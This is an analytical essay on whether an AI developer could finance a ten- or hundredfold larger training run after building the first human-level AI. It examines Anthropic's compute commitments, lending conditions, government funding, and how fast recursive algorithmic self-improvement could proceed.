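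Against this, Anthropic has promised to pay $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for computing. The dates in the table come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| When Anthropic expects to pay | Amount |
|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | about $381 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449 billion |

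Anthropic can easily cover the first year, since it has more than three times the cash needed. Costs in the next period average about $117 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October. It can pay those costs only if its revenue keeps growing or investors provide more money.

Anthropic could escape some of these payments. According to a prospectus passage quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion then committed either depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or getting permits, or comes with a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion falls due in the first year. The other $680 billion or so is firmer. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $45 billion even if it leaves the machines idle, and it can cancel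 only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract.

The SpaceX contract is more flexible. Its $120.5 billion is a maximum, and the 90-day exit clause takes effect when the initial periods end in January and March 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). But Anthropic expects to pay another $150–175 billion under agreements that the total leaves out because they set no dollar amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026).

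Anthropic could therefore find $100 billion for a training system, though it would have to raise more money soon afterwards. It could not find $1 trillion. In November it sold about 7% of itself at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. To raise $1 trillion by selling the same share, it would have to be worth about $14 trillion. Investors might value the owner of the first human-level AI that highly, but they have never valued any company at close to that much.

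The commitments also make a larger run easier in one respect, because they give Anthropic the use of computers that other companies are paying to build, and it could use many of them for a single model. A developer that reaches human level in 2029, say, would already have a growing supply of machines under contract.

### Cotra's 1% cap

Cotra's forecast assumes that no one would spend more than 1% of the yearly output of the world's largest economy on one training run. Her reference cases were the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme. Each took about 0.4% of American output in its most expensive year. (The 0.8% that Berg and Ho use for Apollo covers all of NASA.) The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, a little under 1% of one year's output at the time, so Cotra's limit would let a single training run take about the same share of a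 year's output as the whole project did.

Epoch AI has used a spending cap of $233 billion, or 1% of a $23.3 trillion economy, about the size of the American economy in 2021. Berg and Ho's budget implies output of about $30.5 trillion, so a 1% cap would now be about $305 billion.

The cap allows more spending than it appears to because it applies only to the run price. If a system costs 15 times as much as a run, a $305 billion run requires a $4.6 trillion system, or 15% of a year's output. That might be acceptable if the machines already existed and had other uses. If somebody had to build them for this run, it would be better to cap the system price, and a $305 billion cap would then allow a run of only about $20 billion.

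Part of Cotra's assumption already looks too cautious. American investment in AI reached 1.4% of output in early 2026, a larger share than either project at its peak. Private investors paid for it, without a war or a space race to prompt them. But they spread the money across many companies and uses, and nobody has yet shown that they will spend anything close to 1% of output on one model. Even the largest training runs of late 2026 probably cost no more than 1/75 of the cap.

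### When investors wake up

In Davidson's model, willingness to pay depends on what AI can already do. Spending on the largest training runs grows at a moderate pace until AI can automate a certain share of cognitive tasks (his best guess is a few percent). Investors then "wake up" to what more capable systems would be worth, and spending grows much faster until developers run short of chips.

Something like this has happened, but it is hard to tell whether it came at the point Davidson expected. Nobody measures the share of tasks that AI could automate, and revenue is a poor substitute because AI companies charge much less than the wages of the people who used to do the work. The cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, when AI was automating very little, so investors seem to have paid more for expected abilities than for existing ones.

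Spending is somewhat less likely to jump suddenly when AI reaches human level, because investors who have been expecting it for years will already have paid for much of what they think it justifies. If investors had ignored AI until then, the first human-level system would come as a shock, and budgets could rise a hundredfold from a low base.

Investors can also change their minds. Davidson's model does not allow for this, because its wake-up depends only on AI's abilities, which never decline in the model. On their first day of trading, Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the price investors had paid. Six days later Claude was no less capable, but the shares fell as low as $73.85, or 11% below that price, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

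### What a $1 trillion system would have to earn

An investor who pays for a training system needs to get the money back, with a return, before the machines wear out or become obsolete. If the profit is the same every year, the amount needed is:

yearly profit = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

K is the system price, r is the yearly return the investor requires and n is the life of the system in years. Profit means revenue minus running costs, before subtracting the cost of the machines. A $1 trillion system with a 15% required return and a five-year life needs a profit of $298 billion a year. A $100 billion system needs a tenth as much, or about $30 billion.

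| Life of the system | $100 billion, 10% return | $100 billion, 20% return | $1 trillion, 10% return | $1 trillion, 20% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | $40 billion | $47 billion | $402 billion | $475 billion |
| Five years | $26 billion | $33 billion | $264 billion | $334 billion |
| Seven years | $21 billion | $28 billion | $205 billion | $277 billion |

These figures are slightly high in one respect, because buildings last longer than chips, and slightly low in another, because a system earns nothing during construction or training. At a 15% return, each year of waiting adds 15% to the profit required.

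The $100 billion system looks affordable based on current business. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of every dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. At that margin, Anthropic would need about $45 billion of extra revenue to make a profit of $30 billion. Its annualized revenue rose by $10 billion in October.

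The $1 trillion system would need about $450 billion of extra revenue, more than five times what Anthropic takes in now. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that the company receives 55% of what businesses spend on API access to language models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). If that share applies to all of Anthropic's usage-based sales, which are about 79% of its revenue, the whole market is worth about $116 billion a year, or about a quarter of the extra revenue needed. Nobody could justify a $1 trillion system unless they expected AI revenue to grow several times over.

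Human-level AI could bring in far more. World output was $118 trillion last year, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). If half of that goes to workers, and half of their pay is for cognitive work, human-level AI could in principle do work that now earns about $30 trillion a year in wages. The required $298 billion is about 1% of that.

But a $1 trillion system could not replace anywhere near all those workers. At Epoch AI's typical price it would draw about 23 gigawatts, and at Colossus 2's ratio of computing power to electricity it would hold about 26 million H100 equivalents. If each copy of the AI needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, it would take up 25 H100s at 40% utilisation, so the system could run about a million copies. Each copy could work day and night, a little over four times the hours of a full-time employee. The system would therefore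 do the work of about 4.6 million people, and would have to make a profit of about $65,000 a year for each person whose work it does.

That is less than skilled staff cost in rich countries, so the investment could pay off even with 2026 chips. But the margin isn't huge, and it depends heavily on the running cost. If each copy needed ten times as much computation, the system would have to earn $650,000 for each worker it replaced, which would rule out most jobs. If each copy needed a tenth as much, $6,500 would be enough.

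The machines could earn this money by running the first human-level AI, so a lender could finance the $1 trillion system without believing that a larger model would be any better. The developer could then spend a few months training the larger model on the system before using it to earn money. At the usual ratio, the training run would take about $67 billion of machine time, the only part of the $1 trillion that would be lost if the larger model turned out to be no better.

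### Why lenders might refuse

Much of the money for AI is borrowed, and lenders became nervous in the autumn of 2026. On October 29, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft lost $900 billion in market value after reporting third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Three of the four had spent more cash than they took in. Alphabet had announced plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta was considering raising $95 billion.

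A week later, the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections set off another fall, because investors expected data centres to be built more slowly. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). By November 25 the Nasdaq-100, an index of mostly technology companies, had briefly fallen 20% below its October record. New tariffs and rising inflation also contributed to the falls.

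The strain is clearest at companies that build data centres with borrowed money and rent them out. CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 were trading at a yield of almost 18%. The cost of insuring against default reached a record for Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

A high interest rate doesn't by itself rule out the $1 trillion system. Over five years, the system would have to earn $320 billion a year at 18%, compared with $264 billion at 10%. The life of the machines matters more, since cutting it from seven years to three roughly doubles the annual profit required at a 10% return. The more serious danger for a developer is that lenders stop lending at any interest rate. Elon Musk claimed in October that they almost had for companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres, but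 he owns a competitor to those companies, and Anthropic's share sale a few weeks later showed that at least one developer could still raise a great deal of money.

Suppliers have kept funding available by taking on some of the risk. In one deal, banks and the investment firm Blackstone are financing a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic can't pay, Broadcom covers the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding debt and whatever the equipment sells for, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). Such guarantees reassure individual lenders but make the companies more dependent on one another. If demand for AI fell so far that Anthropic couldn't pay, Broadcom would have to cover this shortfall while its own sales were falling.

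Competition is another reason for doubt. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay most of its computing bills whatever happens, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, its customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. In a Capgemini survey, 59% of executives at large companies said they planned to use more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

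This would apply to human-level AI too. If a rival could match it within a year for a fraction of the training cost, the price of its work would fall towards the cost of running it. Suppose competition pushes the price down to a tenth of the wages it replaces. To bring in $450 billion, the industry would then have to replace $4.5 trillion of wages, or 15% of the world's pay for cognitive work. A $1 trillion system could do that only if each copy needed much less computation than assumed above. Customers would keep most of the benefit, and investors might never recover their money even though the AI had transformed the economy.

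The developer could also decline. Amodei promised on the day of Anthropic's debut to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). An immediate hundredfold repeat would break that promise. He has also described buying computing power based on a pessimistic revenue forecast, near the bottom tenth of possible outcomes, because a developer that buys too much may be unable to pay. A company that followed that rule would not borrow $1 trillion because of one impressive model. But these are a chief executive's statements of intent, made before anyone had a human-level AI to make money from.

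### Whether a government would pay

A government could pay for the repeat even if the system never made a profit. Spending $1 trillion over three years would cost the American government about $333 billion a year, or 1.1% of output. That is more than NASA received at its peak, but about a third of what the country spends on defence. The government can borrow at a much lower interest rate than CoreWeave. At 4% interest, a $1 trillion system with a five-year life would cost it about $225 billion a year.

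A government might not have to buy the system. If it guaranteed a developer's debts, as Broadcom has done on a smaller scale, private lenders would put up the money and taxpayers would lose only if the project failed. It could also commit in advance to buying the AI's services.

If the $10 billion covered only the run that produced the first human-level AI, repeating it would require a $15 trillion system. Spread over three years, the cost would be 16% of American output each year. The United States has spent a larger share on a single purpose only during major wars. Even with that spending, factories could not produce the chips in time.

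American politics showed little sign of such a programme in late 2026. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that voters had just backed limits on data centres. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, so a developer and its government might disagree about the purpose of a joint project.

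That could change quickly if human-level AI arrived. The United States paid for the atomic bomb because it feared that Germany would build one first, and for Apollo because the Soviet Union was ahead in space. A government that believed a foreign rival was about to train a superintelligent system might spend 1% of output without requiring a financial return. A government that believed the system would escape human control would have a strong reason to forbid the training run. Officials would have to choose between those beliefs with very little evidence from any system above human level.

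## Allowing for progress without new spending

The company in the scenario could also keep its budget the same and use its human-level AI for AI research. Better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model, so a hundredfold gain in efficiency would have the same effect as a hundredfold increase in budget. For this reason, one person who answered the 2025 question wasn't worried about the $1 trillion repeat. Developers were already concentrating on algorithms, and this person expected AI to take over much of that research before anyone spent the extra money. If so, the price of the first human-level AI hardly matters, because a developer that had already spent all it could raise could still make rapid progress.

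### How the loop grows or fades

Better algorithms also reduce the computation each copy of an AI needs, so more copies can run on the same chips. If those copies do the research on algorithms, each gain in efficiency increases the number of copies looking for the next one.

But improvements also get harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives examples of easy gains that developers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from training data. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping chips improving at their traditional pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They also point out that a developer could run 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving other work off its machines.

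Suppose the AI does all the research, the hardware stays the same, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Twice as many copies can then work on the next doubling. If it needs twice as much research as the first, it also takes six months, and progress stays steady. If it needs only 1.4 times as much, it takes about four months, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before. If it needs four times as much, it takes a year, and the one after that takes two years.

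Economists describe this with the *returns to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The loop speeds up if the returns are above one and fades if below one. The table assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much research.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Returns to research | Length of the first four doublings, in months | Time to a hundredfold gain |
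|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 18 months |
| 2× | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 4× | 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | about 50 years |

A fading loop could still raise efficiency quickly at first. If a human-level AI supplied enough labour for the first doubling to take only one month, efficiency would rise 16-fold in 15 months, even with returns of 0.5. A hundredfold gain would take about eight years in total.

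The arithmetic for an accelerating loop eventually gives an impossible result. In the top row of the table, efficiency becomes infinite after 20 months. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) notes that the usual model sets no limit on how much research can happen at once. In practice, some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish.

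Ho and Whitfill also estimated the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring research by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above one in all three fields, but the ranges included values below one. Counting a field's papers also misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a design feature of language models that was inspired by work in computer vision.

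Another weakness of the usual model is that it treats enough poor researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli therefore separates *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, the amount of research it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. Both have to improve quickly. If AI can't do some of the tasks, human researchers will still slow down the rest, even with more copies running. If AI can do more tasks but gets no more efficient, the same computing power has to cover more work.

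Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95% interval for efficiency is 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that vary all the inputs, the loop sustains itself 49% of the time. This share rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

A human-level AI could already do nearly all research tasks, so the efficiency figure matters more here, and it is almost exactly at the threshold. But Tadepalli's model covers only the computing power that runs the AI researchers, not what they need for experiments and training. A shortage of either could stop a loop that the model predicts would continue.

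### Why experiments might hold research back

A million AI researchers could produce far more ideas than their developer has the computing power to test. Whether this limits progress depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But if they still have to test every important idea in a large training run, extra researchers soon stop helping.

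Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how developers had spent their money. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. From these they estimated the *elasticity of substitution*, which is roughly the percentage rise in computing power per researcher when pay rises 1% relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above one, labour can replace computing power well enough for the loop to continue on fixed hardware, provided the returns to research are high enough. If it is below one, the shortage of computing power eventually stops the loop in almost any plausible case.

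One estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which favours the loop. Another reversed that result by assuming that researchers need experiments close in size to the leading models. Such experiments have become more expensive because models have grown faster than computing has become cheaper. This second estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

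The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for each company's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's later estimates suggest the proportion varies a lot between companies. Whitfill and Wu also had to estimate many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

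Ho and Whitfill consider a case in between, where labour can partly replace computing power. They put computing's share of research spending at about two-thirds, which means that a hundredfold increase in researchers raises total research effort only 4.6-fold. This cuts the returns to research to about a third, so all their estimates of those returns fall below one. On their figures for leading developers, each doubling of efficiency would take about 1.6 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, a hundredfold gain would take about 20 years.

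The price of the first system has some effect on the loop because the research needs experiments. A developer that used a tenth of its yearly R&D compute for the final run could do about ten experiments of that size in a year, or a thousand at a hundredth of the size. If the final run took the whole year's R&D compute, the developer could do only one full-size experiment a year. An expensive first system would therefore slow the research if small experiments were a poor guide to large ones.

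AI may also speed up only part of the work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider a system that divides its computing power between two processes. If each uses half and AI reduces one's use to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. They expect some progress to come in spurts of this kind. They also think AI could get much better at tasks that software can check, including parts of AI research, while improving slowly at messier work. Algorithms that help mainly at larger scales would also bring smaller gains on fixed hardware.

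### Whether the loop is sustaining itself yet

Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much a better model would have to help researchers for AI progress to keep accelerating without more computing power or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Their condition has three parts:

returns to research × gain in research effort from better AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

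They put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had each grown about threefold a year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a tenfold improvement in algorithms adds about 15 points to the index, so each point takes roughly a 15% gain in efficiency. With returns of 1, the next point needs about 15% more research effort. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

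The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% per point. The total gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

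Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from people judging their own work, and research needs more than labour. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in 2026, and research inputs still grow threefold, the returns to research are about 2. The threshold then falls to about 7% per point, and the self-reported 9% would be enough. But research inputs may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold.

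In notes published by METR (2026), two of the economists who wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and they and their colleagues think each additional point probably helps researchers more than the last. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because it models a loop that can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible.

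<!-- -->

Developers' figures show that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of their research. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An OpenAI chart described by Willison (2026) shows the typical researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. These figures measure how much AI the researchers used, and are weak evidence of how much faster they made progress.

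Anthropic has tried to measure AI's contribution more directly. It reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so outsiders have little way to check them. Even if the figure is right, research may not have sped up much. If the work Claude led had previously taken 26% of the time and now took none, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

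Anthropic researchers also compared Claude's decisions about research with those of people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models. This comparison is more relevant to human-level AI than the amount of code Claude writes, because choosing good experiments is how extra labour could make up for scarce computing power. But this is also the company's own result, and a better decision on one step doesn't show that the AI could run a whole research programme.

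### How this changes the importance of price

Suppose the training system for the first human-level AI costs $1 trillion and nobody can pay for a larger one. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the same machines could train a model with a hundred times as much effective compute after about four years. If AI researchers doubled the pace, so that algorithms improved ninefold a year, this would take about two years. A developer with plenty of money would need about three years to obtain a hundred times as much computing power. A high initial price therefore doesn't rule out rapid progress.

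Fixed hardware would still be a handicap. Effective compute has recently grown 15-fold a year. To match that without more hardware, developers would have to improve algorithms 15-fold a year, which is about two and a half times as fast as now on a logarithmic scale. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of recent progress to computing power, so on its assumptions software would have to improve twice as fast as now.

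A low first price helps because the developer can increase computing power and improve algorithms at the same time. By the earlier estimate, a developer could use about 15 times as much computing power within a year of a first run on a system like Colossus 2. If algorithms also became three times as efficient in that year, effective compute would rise 45-fold. If they became nine times as efficient, it would rise 135-fold, passing a hundredfold gain in about a year instead of two.

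One advantage of an expensive system is that it can run more AI researchers. On the earlier assumptions, a $1 trillion system could run about a million copies and a $10 billion system about 10,000. Even 10,000 is nearly twice Anthropic's staff of about 5,300, according to the blog thezvi. This advantage disappears if the first system is expensive because each copy takes far more computation to run.

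A hundredfold gain from research could also be worth more than a hundredfold increase in budget, because researchers can look for methods that fix the weaknesses a larger training run would leave in place. For instance, they might find a way for models to learn from fewer examples.

Developers are more likely to choose this route than the $1 trillion repeat. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, using AI to improve AI is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Outsiders would also find this route harder to notice, because a developer could improve its algorithms on machines it already has, while a $1 trillion system needs lenders, building permits and a large share of the world's chips. Ho and Whitfill warn that AI progress could speed up greatly before most of the world knew about it.

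## Testing the $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion cases

The first human-level AI could have a price of $10 billion, $100 billion or $1 trillion, and that price could cover the whole training system or only the training run, so there are six cases to test. In each case, the repeat could be ten or a hundred times larger.

The table shows how long a leading developer that can raise the money would wait between the first run and the start of the repeat. It is based on a system costing 15 times as much as a run and American output of $31 trillion a year. At $44 billion per gigawatt, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 costs about $42 billion, so $1 trillion buys about 24 of them. The waits are based on the earlier estimates that one developer could gather 5 times the computing power of Colossus 2 in three months, 15 times in a year and 70 times in three years. Waits of more than three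 years depend on growth continuing at the same pace.

| What the first price pays for | Tenfold repeat (share of US output) | Wait | Hundredfold repeat (share of US output) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion system | $100 billion (0.3%) | under 3 months | $1 trillion (3%) | 1½ years |
| $10 billion run, $150 billion system | $1.5 trillion (5%) | 2 years | $15 trillion (48%) | 5 years |
| $100 billion system | $1 trillion (3%) | 1½ years | $10 trillion (32%) | 4½ years |
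| $100 billion run, $1.5 trillion system | $15 trillion (48%) | 3 years | $150 trillion (480%) | out of reach |
| $1 trillion system | $10 trillion (32%) | 3 years | $100 trillion (320%) | out of reach |
| $1 trillion run, $15 trillion system | $150 trillion (480%) | out of reach | $1,500 trillion (4,800%) | out of reach |
| Capability gained, in every case | 10 months of recent progress | | 20 months of recent progress | |

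The repeat puts a company ahead of the usual trend only if it brings more months of progress than the company spends waiting for it. With a $10 billion system, a tenfold repeat can start within three months and brings ten months of progress. For a hundredfold repeat, the wait is about as long as the progress gained. With a $100 billion system, the company would wait a year and a half for a tenfold repeat that brings the same ten months of progress, so a rival that kept up with the trend would overtake the company.

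This comparison is rough. The trend includes better algorithms, which the company in the scenario doesn't use but could. Rivals might also fall behind the trend if they had run out of money themselves. And a hundredfold increase may be worth more than 20 months if human-level AI turns out to be cheap.

### Longer runs and existing machines

The company would have to buy only part of the larger system. The hundredfold repeat of a $10 billion system needs about 24 times the computing power of Colossus 2 for three and a half months, or 12 times for seven months. A company as large as forecasters expect OpenAI to be at the end of 2026 would have about three times the computing power of Colossus 2 in its research machines alone. For the seven-month run, it would need nine more systems the size of Colossus 2, which would cost about $380 billion. If it also stopped serving customers, it would need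 only six, for about $250 billion. The repeat would then take around 1% of American output instead of 3%.

The same savings apply to a tenfold repeat of a $100 billion system, which needs the same amount of computing power. They matter much less for a hundredfold repeat of that system, because training for twice as long and using all the research machines would still leave the company about $4.9 trillion short.

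Chips also get cheaper over time. If price-performance keeps improving by about 50% a year, a training run with ten times the compute of one on a $1 trillion system would need a system costing about $3 trillion three years later, or $1.5 trillion if the run lasted twice as long. Many of the first system's chips would be close to wearing out by then, so the company would have to replace them anyway. The company could afford such an increase, but it would be ordinary growth rather than a sudden jump.

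### The jump that Andy Jones expected in 2020

Shortly after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Jones (2020) made a prediction that closely resembles the scenario. *Are We in an AI Overhang?* argued that GPT-3 would, within months, lead Google, Facebook and similar companies to start projects a hundred times larger. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing and perhaps another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital investment, so a $1 billion project would take about 1% of that. Jones thought the companies could already afford such a project and would pay for it once their executives saw language models as a source of profit.

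Jones also considered possible obstacles. He estimated that GPT-3 had used chips worth about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so a few projects a hundred times larger could take all the data-centre chips Nvidia made. Connecting hundreds of thousands of chips might require new methods that took more than a few months to test. Competition could drive profits towards zero, since nothing like a drug patent protects a trained model, but he doubted that this would matter much while there was so much human work to replace.

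Nine months after Jones's post, nobody had announced a model trained with close to a hundred times GPT-3's computation, and he conceded that events had fallen well short of his fears. GPT-4 came out two years and eight months after the post. It used nearly 70 times as much computation as GPT-3, but its final training run cost only about eight times as much because a dollar bought far more computation by then.

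Spending on a single training run took about five years to rise a hundredfold. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or 98 times Jones's figure for GPT-3. (The $710 million calculated earlier for Grok 4 assumes that each chip does less work per hour.) At the 2.4-fold yearly growth that Cottier and colleagues measured, a hundredfold rise would take 5.3 years.

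Training costs may have grown more slowly recently. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to show that the cost of the most expensive training run rose only about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, after inflation. At 2.4-fold a year, it would have risen about 18-fold. But the data cover only some models, and developers have disclosed very little about the newest ones.

A developer's total computing budget can grow faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion by the third quarter of 2026, a 92-fold increase in about three years. This spending includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic also started from a small base, so a company that already had the world's largest budget could not easily match that growth.

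Jones seems to have been right that companies had the money but wrong about how readily they would spend it. A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that Google's researchers, unlike OpenAI's, did not believe that making models larger would be enough. Jones later said that persuading people with large budgets was much harder than he had expected.

Investors would need less persuading if an AI could already do skilled people's jobs, but they also have less unused money left to spend. In 2020, Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent about $60 billion on capital projects, or 12,000 times the cost of GPT-3's computing. In 2026, they plan to spend about $590 billion, only 200 to 600 times the likely cost of the largest training run.

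Chips are also scarcer relative to the largest projects. On Jones's figures, a project a hundred times larger than GPT-3 would have needed about three months of Nvidia's data-centre sales. A system a hundred times larger than Colossus 2 would need more than three years of the whole industry's output at the 2026 rate.

### Why a $10 billion run may leave little headroom

If spending stays on trend, the largest training run will cost $10 billion in mid-2029. The developer would have a $150 billion system by then. The developer and its rivals might also be using a large share of the world's AI chips, in which case it couldn't expand much by taking over machines from other companies.

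Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In its illustration, the two companies start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, reaching about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. Taking over everyone else's machines would let them grow fivefold from a 20% share, but only by a quarter from an 80% share.

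After that, the leading developers' computing power could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, even allowing for better chips. If it spent $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to spend more than $8 trillion in 2030, over a quarter of current US GDP. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

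The machines a company might want to take over are also already in use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even nearly $700 billion a year in capital spending isn't enough to meet demand for computing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the amount of text the world's chips can process for users grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. Human-level AI would make the shortage worse, because every chip that could run a copy would be worth more. Its developer would then give up more income by using its machines for training.

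If rivals also tried to build $1 trillion systems, five leading developers would need $5 trillion, about five years of capital spending at the level expected for 2027. They would bid up the price of chips, memory and electricity, so each would get less than a hundredfold increase for its $1 trillion. A developer could try to avoid this by keeping its human-level AI secret, but it would then have to borrow an enormous sum without showing lenders the AI, which would be their best reason to lend.

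A $10 billion *system* would leave more headroom, but present methods seem unlikely to produce human-level AI on one. OpenAI's Abilene site costs about three times as much, and a three-and-a-half-month run on a $10 billion system would cost about $670 million, which is probably less than the largest runs of 2026 cost. Developers have larger budgets than this, and their models still fall short of human level. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

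The methods of 2026 might become efficient enough in a few years to train a human-level AI on a $10 billion system, but the leading developers would probably have trained one on more expensive systems before then. The first human-level AI could still come from a $10 billion system if somebody suddenly found a much better method.

### An unexpected algorithm

Headroom is largest when software, not computing power, is the last thing needed for human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) discusses an argument, made by other researchers in several versions, that computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap and that somebody will probably develop the software for human-level AI within about two decades of that. If the software comes last, computers keep improving in the meantime, so the first human-level AI uses only a small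 part of the computing power available. The first system will probably use nearly all the computing power its developer can afford if that was the last thing missing.

Steven Byrnes expects the software to come last. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that human intelligence depends mainly on a fairly simple learning algorithm in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and that nobody yet understands this algorithm. It must be very general, because people have used it to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes guesses that, with a similar algorithm, about one gaming graphics chip would be enough both to train a human-level AI from scratch and to run it at human speed.

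He expects the training to take a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4, released in early 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A thousandth of that would cost about $30,000 at 2026 rental prices, and a run 10,000 times larger would cost about $300 million, less than Grok 4 cost. A company with the computers OpenAI is expected to have for research could do the larger run in under two days, if the algorithm could use so many chips at once.

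Byrnes thinks AI could then advance rapidly to superintelligence without a huge loan or recursive self-improvement. Once the new kind of AI starts to look impressive, he expects researchers to need no more than about 30 person-years of further work to get there. The chips to run many copies would already exist. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million copies of a leading model at once. A brain-like AI might need more or less memory than that model, but its developer wouldn't have to build chip factories first.

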